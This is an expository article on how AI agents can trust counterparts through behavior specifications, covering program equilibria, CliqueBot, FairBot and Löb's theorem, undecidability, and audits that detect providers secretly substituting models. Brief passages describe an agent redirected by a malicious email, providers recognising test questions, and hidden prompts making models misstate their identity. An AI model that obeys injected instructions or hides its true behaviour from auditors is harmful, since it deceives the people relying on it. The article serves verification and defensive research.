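# Trusting another AI by its behavior specification rather than its exact code

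## What it means to trust a program by its behavior

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person or an organization, called its principal. Today, agents are usually built around a large language model. They have begun to do business with other agents whose principals want something different, and each side needs a reason to expect the other agent, called its counterpart, to do what the two agreed.

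*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of a family whose AI agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency built its agent and runs it for its own business. The family can see neither that agent's code nor its model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Written instructions leave the family exposed because they cannot force the agency's agent to comply. Even if told not to, it might steer the booking toward a hotel that pays the agency a commission, or follow a malicious email that redirects it halfway through the job.

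The family has to base its trust on what it can learn about the counterpart's behavior, because it has no way to apply the strictest remedy, which would be to check that the counterpart runs an exact, known program.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and program games

Game theorists model this kind of difficulty with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. For the trip, cooperating might mean that the agency's agent searches properly and the family's agent pays promptly; defecting would mean skimping on the search, or withholding the money. Each player cares only about its own payoff. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these numbers, with the first player's payoff first in each cell:

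| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets exactly 1 more whatever the other player does: 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Playing only once matters because in a long relationship a player can answer a defection by defecting later. Here, the family may never use this agency again.

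Better prediction alone does not give an agent a reason to cooperate. Even if the family's agent is certain that its counterpart will cooperate, it earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Cooperating can earn more only if the counterpart's choice depends on what sort of agent it faces. Suppose the counterpart cooperates with probability $a$ when it faces an agent that will cooperate, and with probability $b$ when it faces one that will defect. Cooperating then earns $3a$ on average, while defecting earns $4b + 1(1-b) = 1 + 3b$, so cooperating earns more when $a - b$ is greater than 1/3. That difference is zero if the counterpart cooperates with everyone or defects against everyone, so defecting earns more in both cases. The useful claims about a counterpart are therefore mostly conditional ones, about what it does when it faces a certain kind of agent.

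For that, the agents need some way of observing each other, and a program game supplies one in its purest form. Each player submits a program instead of an action, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, built the idea on an old observation of John von Neumann's, that a computer program is both a set of instructions to execute and a file that other programs can read. If the players submit programs $p_1$ and $p_2$, then $p_1(p_2)$ is the action that $p_1$ outputs after reading $p_2$, and player 1 receives

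$$u_1\big(p_1(p_2),\; p_2(p_1)\big),$$

where $u_1$ is simply player 1's entry in the table above. A program that never finishes running needs some default action, and defection is the natural one. The game underneath remains a single simultaneous choice; the players have gained only the ability to make that choice depend on the other side's text.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which each player's choice is a program, so no player can gain by replacing only its own. Two programs that always defect form an equilibrium because no replacement can earn more than 1 against a program that always defects. Two programs that always cooperate do not, because either player could switch to a program that always defects and earn 4. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if each program would respond to such a switch. The oldest program that does so cooperates only with exact copies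 of itself, which Oesterheld calls brittle.

Few agents in commercial use resemble a short program that another program can read through. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, moved the model a step toward neural networks by letting players choose numbers instead of program texts. In their simplest version each player picks a single number. Raising it makes the player's own cooperation more likely and also, with a strength they call $\gamma$, the other player's. Both players then adjust their own numbers step by step to raise their own payoffs, starting close to the point where each cooperates half the time. The three researchers proved that the players move toward cooperation when $\gamma$ is above a threshold and toward defection when it is below. Writing $T$, $R$, $P$ and $S$ for the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is

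$$\gamma^* = \frac{T + P - R - S}{R + T - P - S} = \frac{4 + 1 - 3 - 0}{3 + 4 - 1 - 0} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

This is the same 1/3 as before, again because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and the other side's cooperation raises it by 3. The result covers only the first direction of movement and assumes that each player's behavior can respond fully to the other's number. Todorov and colleagues list "certifiable properties instead of full parameter disclosure" among the extensions still to be worked out, and the family needs something like that.

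### Implementation and behavior specification

An agent's implementation is everything that produces its behavior: code, model weights, instructions, tools and settings. A behavior specification describes, in formal or ordinary language, what the agent will or will not do, and leaves its makers free to choose how to build it. An example is "The agent never commits more than 2,000 euros of the family's money." A hundred-line script or a large language model behind a spending limit could satisfy this specification.

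Many different programs can behave identically. For example, one program might return "cooperate" outright, while another adds two and two and returns "cooperate" if the result is four. These programs are behaviorally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output on every input, but comparing their text would still distinguish them. Comparing behavior directly also has a limit, because no algorithm can determine for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent.

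Most useful specifications require much less than equivalence. The spending clause doesn't cover whether the hotel is any good. This helps the agency, which can keep its methods private and change its model next month without breaking the agreement, but the family is guaranteed only what the clause covers. Ciliberto and colleagues concede that enforcement cannot fix an agreement with the wrong terms, and that some requirements, such as whether a hotel suits a family, need a judgment that no formula can provide.

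The family usually won't have the implementation, so it can't skip the specification and work out the behavior from the code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found 23 of them fully closed. The other seven had published only their framework, the code that surrounds the model. Two of these, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, run on proprietary models, so outsiders can read the framework but can't inspect the model's weights.

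Companies that develop the models keep much more than the weights secret. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 developers scores out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but they had changed both their criteria and their list of companies, so the drop probably overstates the change in conduct. Disclosure is still low, and lowest on topics such as training data and computing power.

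Standards for communication between agents also assume that each agent may keep its internals private. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a standard for agents that delegate work to one another, listed "opaque execution" among its guiding principles. This means that agents work together based on the capabilities they declare and do not need to share their plans or how their tools work. The same is true of the current version. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, writes that a client gets no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan.

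Agents also get updated. Staufer and colleagues report that 24 of their 30 agents either first appeared or received major new agent features in 2024 and 2025. That count combines launches with revisions, so it is only a rough indicator of how quickly a record of the exact implementation would go out of date. A check tied to one version fails at the next release, even if nothing the family cares about has changed.

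If the agency offered to show everything anyway, the family would receive the model's weights, an enormous array of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, contrast this with ordinary source code, which outsiders can inspect, test and in some cases formally verify. The weights alone also don't determine what the agent does. The same model acts differently with different instructions and tools, and Staufer and colleagues point out that the behaviors that matter for safety emerge from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model.

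Often no single party has all of these pieces. HubSpot, a business-software company, sells a platform called Breeze on which customers set up their own agents. The customer fills in the instruction templates and sets the permissions, and OpenAI supplies the models. The customer cannot inspect how the model behaves, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way a customer will use it. A travel agency with this kind of agent could not hand over the full implementation even if it wanted to.

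### Three questions for any claim of trust

The family's agent is left with claims about behavior. Any such claim invites three questions:

1. What exactly does it claim about behavior?
2. What evidence supports the claim?
3. What ties that evidence to the system that is actually running?

Suppose the agency promises that its agent stays within a client's budget. Another agency could make the same promise in the same words and mean something quite different. The promise might cover every booking or only the typical one, it might or might not count fees, and it might not hold once somebody tries to trick the agent.

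The evidence could be a mathematical proof, which covers every case its assumptions allow, or a record of tests, which covers the cases someone thought to test. At present, there is often no evidence. In their index of 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results disclosed by the developer for 25 and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a system card, a developer's published account of a system's risks and evaluations, that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model.

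The link between the evidence and the running system is the easiest part to overlook. Suppose an independent laboratory tested the agency's agent in March and found that it kept to the budget every time, and the family books in June. Even a careful test report doesn't show that the agent running in June is the one the laboratory tested.

This is a practical worry for customers of language models, who typically send requests to a model on someone else's machines. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that advertise and bill for one model while secretly running another. Even a small change, such as storing the weights at lower numerical precision or training the model a little further, might affect its safety. A dishonest provider could also try to recognize test questions and treat them differently, or mix answers from the advertised model with answers from the substitute.

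A provider that mixes in answers from a substitute model is hard to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) models a provider that sends each request to a substitute independently with probability $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.05, nineteen answers in twenty are genuine on average, but a job of twenty requests will include at least one substitute answer with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The auditing method in *API-TAIL* requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, so that the auditor can run the model locally and compare. The family has no such copy, so it can't use this method. The method must also avoid flagging honest providers that deploy the same model in different ways, and its target is a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest provider in the evaluation.

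In a program game, the rules guarantee that the program a player reads is the program that runs. In practice, something or somebody has to provide that guarantee.

### The trusted base

A scheme's trusted base consists of the parts that must work correctly for its guarantee to hold. For example, under the scheme of Ciliberto and colleagues, the travel agency's agent runs inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, and can act on the outside world only through it. Before the Airlock carries out a booking, the agent must supply a machine-checkable proof that the booking keeps to the agreed terms. A false proof will fail the check even if the agent is careless, compromised or working against the family. The trusted base therefore includes neither the agent nor the agency's goodwill.

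The trusted base contains the small program that checks the proofs, the rest of the Airlock's software, and the descriptions of what each tool does in the world. The descriptions look like the weak point. Suppose the booking tool's description caps the charge, including fees, but a hotel then adds a local tax. The family goes over budget even though the proof was valid and the checker worked. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore want a designated party to be responsible for each such assumption.

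The family also has to know that the machine is running the published Airlock software and not an altered copy. The scheme relies on attestation, in which a machine gives a remote party a signed statement of what software it is running. The family must therefore also trust the hardware and the company that made it.

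## Cooperating only with an exact copy

The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself goes back, as Oesterheld notes, to Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988). Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz later presented versions of their own. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the whole program amounts to one rule:

> If the counterpart's text is identical to this program's text, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

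In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, because those copies form a clique.

CliqueBot needs its own text to make the comparison. Tennenholtz's programming language provides this directly, because any program can compare player 1's file with player 2's. In a language without this feature, the programmer can write CliqueBot as a quine, a program that reproduces its own text. A quine stores most of its text as data and uses that data twice, once to reproduce the code and once to reproduce the quoted data inside it.

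If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 3, so two copies of CliqueBot form a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a counterpart that defects, because it cooperates only with a copy of itself, which also cooperates.

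Copies can spread even among defectors. Nakayama's *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* adds Howard's version of the program to the same payoff table as a third strategy, next to always cooperating and always defecting. The program gets 1 against a defector, the same as a defector would, and 3 against a copy of itself. A few copies in a population of defectors therefore do as well as the defectors, and better whenever they meet each other.

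### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz showed that the same trick supports far more than mutual cooperation. His result is a folk theorem, the game theorists' name for a theorem that lists every payoff players can sustain in equilibrium. It depends on each player's threat point, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible:

$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i}),$$

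where $s_i$ is player $i$'s strategy and $s_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1, because a player facing a defector can always get 1 by defecting too. The theorem covers any game with finitely many players and actions. A set of payoffs can come from a program equilibrium exactly when the players could reach it by choosing their actions, possibly at random and independently, and every player gets at least the threat point.

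To see how much this allows, let player 1 cooperate with probability $p$ and player 2 with probability $q$. Their average payoffs are

$$1 - p + 3q \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - q + 3p.$$

If both players always cooperate ($p = q = 1$), each gets 3. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability 1/2 ($p = 1$, $q = 1/2$), player 1 gets 1.5 and player 2 gets 3.5. This unequal outcome is also an equilibrium. Both players submit the same program, which contains instructions for each role. If the two texts match, player 1 cooperates and player 2 flips a coin to decide whether to cooperate. If they differ, the program defects. Player 1 can't gain by submitting a different program, because that would bring at most 1.

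The exact-copy check enforces whatever deal the text contains, fair or unfair, and the players have to agree on that text before the game starts. In the earlier example, the family and the travel agency would have to run one shared program containing both the customer's role and the agency's role, so the agency could not keep its half private.

The construction also works with more than two players. Tennenholtz's general program compares every player's text with its own, and if one player's text differs, the other players hold that player to the threat point. Oesterheld notes that none of the more flexible programs since proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma is enough to prove the theorem for games with any number of players.

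### One changed character

CliqueBot compares text, so it defects over differences that don't affect behavior. If one author calls a variable `other` and the second calls it `opponent`, the two CliqueBots defect against each other and each player gets 1 instead of 3. An extra space has the same effect, as does writing one program in Python and the other in Lisp. Barasz and colleagues point out that using different schemes to encode programs as numbers also causes defection, and they compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

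An obvious fix is to have each program cooperate with any program whose text is on an accepted list. Barasz and colleagues find this still brittle, because the programmer must already have worked out which programs belong on the list, and must include only those that would cooperate in return. The lists are also awkward to build, since two programs can't each quote the other in full without each being longer than the other. Programmers can get around this by attaching one shared list to every program and omitting that list from the program texts it contains. But then every program must carry an identical list. If the agency adds an entry in June and the family still has the May list, their programs no longer recognize each other.

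Nakayama replaces the list with a rule that admits infinitely many programs. A program's "descendants" are the versions that somebody could produce by adding redundant instructions to it. With two redundant instructions to choose from, $n$ additions give $2^n$ different texts. An algorithm can check whether two programs share an ancestor, so a program can cooperate with those that share its ancestor and defect against all others. Redundant instructions then no longer prevent cooperation, but the program still defects against an independently written one, even if the two behave identically.

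A CliqueBot can defect against a program that behaves exactly as it does. Let $T$ be the exact text of one CliqueBot, and suppose a second program cooperates if its counterpart's text is $T$ and otherwise defects. The two programs are behaviorally equivalent, since each cooperates with the text $T$ and with nothing else. When they meet, however, the second program reads $T$ and cooperates, while the original reads a different text and defects, so the original earns 4 and the second program earns 0. If the second program meets a copy of itself, both defect. Nakayama proves that every rule of the kin type leaves some program in the second program's position.

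### Why no program can recognize all its equals

The natural fix is to ignore the text and cooperate with any program that is behaviorally equivalent to one's own, but no program can carry out this rule. If one could, the imitator would be safe and variable names would not matter.

The reason is the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If such an algorithm existed, somebody could write a program that applies it to the program's own text, then runs forever if the algorithm predicts "stops" and stops if it predicts "runs forever". The algorithm would be wrong about that program.

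Now take any machine $M$, meaning a program together with its input, and a reference program $R$ that always finishes and returns either "cooperate" or "defect". Build a new program $P$ that does the following with an input $x$:

1. Run $M$ for as many steps as $x$ has characters.
2. If $M$ has not stopped by then, return whatever $R$ returns on $x$.
3. If $M$ has stopped, return the opposite.

$P$ always halts, because it runs $M$ for a limited number of steps and then runs $R$ at most once. If $M$ never halts, $P$ agrees with $R$ on every input. If $M$ halts after $k$ steps, $P$ disagrees with $R$ on every input of $k$ or more characters. So $P$ is behaviorally equivalent to $R$ exactly when $M$ never halts, and anyone who could decide this equivalence could solve the halting problem.

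Suppose a program cooperated with every program that behaves as it does, and with no others. We could use it as $R$, build $P$ from it, and have it read $P$. It would cooperate if $M$ never halts and defect if $M$ does, which would give us a general test for halting. No such test can exist, so the program cannot exist either.

Both $P$ and $R$ always return an answer, so the argument doesn't depend on strange or unfinished programs. Testing can't always settle whether the two behave the same. If $M$ stops after a million steps, $P$ and $R$ agree on every input shorter than a million characters. Trying longer and longer inputs will eventually reveal any difference, but if there is none, the search never ends.

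Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from equivalence to nearly every property of a program's behavior. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. One such property is "never commits more than 2,000 euros". A computer can easily check whether a program "contains fewer than a thousand characters", because that concerns only its text. Nakayama uses the theorem to rule out both cooperation among all behavioral equals and a program that recognizes every kin-recognizing program, regardless of family.

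Real computers have limited memory, and a commercial language model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length. With finitely many inputs, comparing two deterministic programs on all of them would in principle settle the matter. But consider only prompts of exactly 100 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are

$$100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$$

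of them. A tester who had tried a trillion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{30}$.

### What remains possible

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every program. Procedures that attempt less can still work.

One option is to restrict the language in which players write their programs. Programs in Tennenholtz's language assign values, compare files and branch, but have no loops, so a checker can go through the branches one by one. Requiring only that every program finishes would still leave equivalence undecidable in many languages, because the program $P$ above needs just a loop with a preset limit.

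Another option is to accept a checker that sometimes returns "unknown". Such a checker is sound if its "yes" is always correct. An agent that uses a sound checker and treats "unknown" as "no" will turn down some trustworthy counterparts but won't accept untrustworthy ones. FairBot follows this pattern by cooperating only when it finds a proof that its counterpart will cooperate.

It is also possible to verify a narrower claim about an agent, such as what it does in its first thousand steps or on a fixed list of cases. This can be checked in finite time. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses a similarly limited definition for written strategies, calling two of them behaviorally equivalent if they treat every member of a given pool alike and every member treats them alike. This is easy to check, but the two may no longer be equivalent once a new strategy joins the pool.

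Random testing can support a claim about most inputs when a tester can't be certain about all of them. If an agent passes 1,000 randomly drawn tests, the tester can state with 95% confidence that it fails on less than about 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way. This bound doesn't extend to other kinds of input, since a program that misbehaves only on very long inputs will pass any number of short tests.

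Finally, someone can enforce a limit while the agent runs. For example, a bank can refuse any payment that would take the family's total above 2,000 euros. The bank doesn't need to predict what the agent will request, because it checks each payment separately, and the check is the same no matter how the agent was built.

### The 2013 tournament

In a 2013 online tournament, people could try analyzing arbitrary programs in practice. Twenty-one entrants each submitted a function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. Each function played every other once, receiving its opponent's source code and having ten seconds to return "cooperate" or "defect". It could search that code for patterns, run it, or ignore it. The top three functions, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored it and acted at random, with the winner biased toward defecting.

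Glass concludes that attempts at analysis had failed thoroughly. The scores from a single round are weak evidence for this, because they depended so much on luck. Three entries cooperated with everybody, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28. When someone later reran the tournament 100 times, those three each averaged about 26.1 points, and the original winner dropped to third place with 34.95.

The rerun doesn't help the case for the analysts, however, because neither of the top two programs owed its place to finding partners that would cooperate conditionally. The new leader, with an average of 37.08, had cooperated in the original round only with the three unconditional cooperators. It defected against everyone else after a nine-second pause, long enough to make an opponent that ran its code twice exceed the time limit. The runner-up had defected in every match.

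The last-placed entry shows the risk of judging a program by its wording. It searched the other program's code for certain words, and it cooperated with the runner-up because that code contained the word "quine". It would also have cooperated with a program that contained nothing but an instruction to defect, because it would have found none of its search words there. Some entrants wrote their programs in a hurry, and many seem to have had little experience with Lisp, so the tournament is better evidence of how hard the task was for them than of what analysis can achieve.

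### Copies of a language model

A CliqueBot for language models would compare two models' weights bit by bit, or compare cryptographic hashes of them, as attestation does with software. Two models with identical weights could still give different answers.

Part of the reason is rounding. On an ordinary computer, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ comes out as 0.6. A language model adds up a very large number of terms, and the order may differ between chips, or on the same chip when it processes a different number of requests together in a batch. The resulting discrepancies are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model writes, and the model then continues from a different text. To make its measurements repeatable to the last bit, *API-TAIL* processes responses one at a time and uses GPU routines that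 always perform the arithmetic in the same way.

Providers also change the numbers deliberately. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory and money. Researchers disagree about whether the result still counts as the same model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, by Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song, treats an undisclosed 8-bit version as a substitution. API-TAIL accepts providers as honest if they advertise 16-bit weights or a common 8-bit format, and sets 4-bit versions aside as a special case. Like someone choosing between CliqueBot and its repair, a customer has to decide which differences matter before anyone can test for them.

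An 8-bit version of a model is very hard to distinguish from the original by its writing. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four open models from their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training texts from each version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, while guessing would give 50%. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger models from smaller ones in the same series about 80% of the time. The 8-bit results don't prove that the versions are equivalent, because the prompts came from a collection of general conversations and the versions may differ only on other kinds of prompts.

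Asking the model what it is helps even less. Cai and colleagues found that models typically gave their family name and developer, but correctly answered questions about details such as their size or quantization less than 5% of the time. A provider can also tamper with the answer by adding a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA". In their tests, this made the models much less reliable about their own names.

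More aggressive quantization can leave a trace. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compares 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a small Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, and finds that the difference is detectable with the right test prompts, though which prompts work depends on the model. It also gives a formula for how many queries an auditor needs. Suppose a provider sends a share $\varepsilon$ of requests to the substitute, and each substituted answer gives itself away with probability $q$. The chance that $m$ queries reveal nothing is about $e^{-\varepsilon q m}$, so keeping that chance below $\delta$ takes

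$$m^* = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon q}$$

queries. If a tenth of requests go to the substitute, a fifth of its answers are recognizable and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing it, that comes to about 150. If the provider diverts only one request in a hundred, it takes about 1,500.

Honest providers also differ in how random they make a model's answers, how strongly they discourage repetition and which default instructions they add, and they usually don't document these settings. API-TAIL assumes that such settings shift all of a provider's answers together, whereas a substitute model adds individual answers that stand out. The auditor scores how surprising each answer is under a local copy of the advertised model, then adjusts a single temperature, the setting that controls randomness, until the scores balance around zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score more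 than three standard deviations above zero, and flags the provider if there are more than honest settings would produce.

The TokenRhythm Technologies team tried its method on 26 services that appeared honest from their documentation and a short test. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each service. When a substitute answered about 10% of 200 requests, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. Two older tests, which the team recalibrated for the same range of honest settings, detected no substitutions in the conditions where the team could compare them.

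API-TAIL was notably poor at detecting an older release of the advertised Qwen model with the same number of parameters. When the older release's answers came from the developer's own platform with default settings, the method never detected a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests, and it detected a 25% substitution only 7% of the time with 200 requests. When the answers came from another provider's service, it detected a 10% substitution 69% of the time. A clean audit is therefore much better evidence against some substitutions than against others, and a customer might get an outdated version by accident or neglect.

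There is evidence that some sellers substitute a different model for the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers and tested 24 model offerings from three popular ones. Eleven of the offerings failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to selected questions with those of known models, and another three deviated substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

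These figures come from a grey market and provide little evidence about official providers. Zhang and colleagues add that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that poor answers on their own could result from an unstable service. They also could not determine whether the resellers changed models over time.

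## FairBot: cooperating when cooperation can be proved

CliqueBot looks at how its counterpart's text is written. Barasz and colleagues proposed a program called FairBot that looks instead at what the text makes the counterpart do:

> If there is a proof that the counterpart cooperates with this program, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

Renaming a variable or switching programming languages doesn't affect this rule. FairBot has to refer to itself, and it can do so with the same quine trick as CliqueBot.

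FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because there is a short proof that CooperateBot will cooperate. DefectBot always defects, so no sound proof of its cooperation exists, and FairBot defects against it.

Two FairBots are a harder case because each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other will, so each one's choice depends on the other's. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that they do cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

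### Peano Arithmetic and Löb's theorem

FairBot needs a fixed set of axioms to define what counts as a proof. Barasz and colleagues use Peano Arithmetic, or PA, a standard set of axioms for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. They include the rules of addition and multiplication and the principle of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and $n+1$ has it whenever $n$ does. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it.

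PA's statements are all about numbers, but any text can be encoded as a number. The claim "this program cooperates when it reads that text" can therefore be written as a claim about numbers, which PA may be able to prove. The claim "there is a PA proof of $\varphi$", which logicians write as $\Box\varphi$, can also be written as a claim about numbers.

Anyone who trusts PA will accept that if PA proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. In symbols, this is $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Surprisingly, PA itself can seldom prove it. Löb's theorem states that

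$$\text{if PA proves } \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then PA proves } \varphi.$$

Take $\varphi$ to be the false statement $0=1$. Then $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ means that PA never proves $0=1$, or equivalently, that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this, it would also prove $0=1$. A consistent PA therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Levine (2026) presents Gödel's theorem as this special case of Löb's theorem in *Math for AI Safety*.

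### Two FairBots by different authors

Suppose the family's programmer writes a FairBot in Python and the travel agency's programmer writes one in Lisp. Let $A$ be "the family's program cooperates with the agency's", and let $B$ be "the agency's program cooperates with the family's". PA can prove each of these lines:

1. $\Box A \to B$ and $\Box B \to A$. This is FairBot's rule, applied to each program. If there is a proof that the family's program cooperates, the agency's program cooperates, and vice versa.
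2. $(\Box A \land \Box B) \to (A \land B)$. This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. $\Box(A \land B) \to (\Box A \land \Box B)$. Anyone with a proof of "$A$ and $B$" also has a proof of $A$ and a proof of $B$.
4. $\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$. This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. $A \land B$. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So there is a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program finds the part that proves the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Only line 1 depends on the programs' code, and it uses just one fact about each program, so it doesn't matter that they are written in different languages.

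Only the last line is surprising, and *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) sketches why it holds. The proof uses a sentence $\Psi$ that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Suppose $\Psi$ has a proof. Then PA can prove both $\Psi$ and that $\Psi$ has a proof, so it can prove that both programs cooperate. The programs will find that proof and cooperate. This reasoning shows that if $\Psi$ has a proof, both programs cooperate, which is what $\Psi$ says. The reasoning is therefore a proof of $\Psi$, and so both programs cooperate.

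FairBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that the counterpart cooperates, and the counterpart does cooperate if everything PA proves about programs is true.

The two FairBots don't even have to use the same axioms. Barasz and colleagues describe one FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" and another that uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent". These axioms contradict each other, yet the two programs cooperate, because both systems contain everything needed for the five lines above. But a false axiom can still hurt the player that relies on it. Consider a program that searches PA for a proof of $0=1$ and cooperates only if it finds one. No such proof exists, so the program defects. A FairBot with the axiom "PA is inconsistent" can prove that the search succeeds, so it cooperates and gets 0.

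### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, although it could safely have defected and got 4. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a defect of FairBot, and they point out that many things in the world behave like CooperateBot without being anyone's partner. Their deliberately silly example is a cold virus that "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse. Nobody is obliged to cooperate with the virus in return.

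Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in PA that the counterpart cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof that the counterpart defects against DefectBot, in PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

The second proof shows that the counterpart's choice depends on whom it faces, and without that dependence cooperating never pays. CooperateBot fails this test because it cooperates with DefectBot too. Each program's payoffs against four counterparts are:

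| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot needs the stronger axioms to recognize counterparts that also look for proofs. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires knowing that PA doesn't prove falsehoods, which PA can't establish about itself. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both proofs, it would no longer cooperate with a copy of itself.

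Barasz and colleagues also prove that some test of this kind is unavoidable. A program that decides purely by what PA can prove about how its counterpart treats it must cooperate with CooperateBot if it provably cooperates with FairBot. This is because FairBot responds to provable cooperation by provably cooperating, so it then differs from CooperateBot only in how it treats other programs.

### A version that finishes

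FairBot as defined above is an idealization, because against DefectBot it would search for a proof forever. Critch (2016) replaced it with a program that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length of $k$ characters and defects if it finds none. Critch, Dennis and Russell call this program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", and later authors call it DupocBot.

Löb's theorem gives no bound on how long a proof will be, so Critch proved a version that works with a length limit. Write $\Box_k\varphi$ for "$\varphi$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters", and let $p[k]$ be "two DupocBots with limit $k$ cooperate". A proof of $p[k]$ within the limit would make both programs cooperate, so $\Box_k\,p[k] \to p[k]$ holds for every $k$, and the proof system can verify this. The bounded theorem then implies that, for every $k$ above some threshold, $p[k]$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters.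 Roughly, this works because one general argument covers every limit. To apply it to a limit of one million, the proof has to include that number, which takes only seven digits. The proof therefore grows far more slowly than the limit.

Nobody has calculated the threshold. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two specific programs in a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest $k$ at which they cooperate. Until someone calculates it, a programmer who picks a limit can't be sure it is large enough for two DupocBots to cooperate.

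The search also takes a lot of computation. The simplest method tries every possible text in alphabetical order, so the work grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about $10^{90}$ texts of 300 symbols, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Critch and colleagues point out that the order of the search doesn't affect the result. If both programs try the known proof of cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But the details of the proof depend on how the two programs are written, so this shortcut works best for largely standardized programs. In 2022, Critch and colleagues conjectured that two DupocBots with a smarter search could run on an ordinary computer and cooperate, but left open how different the two programs could be.

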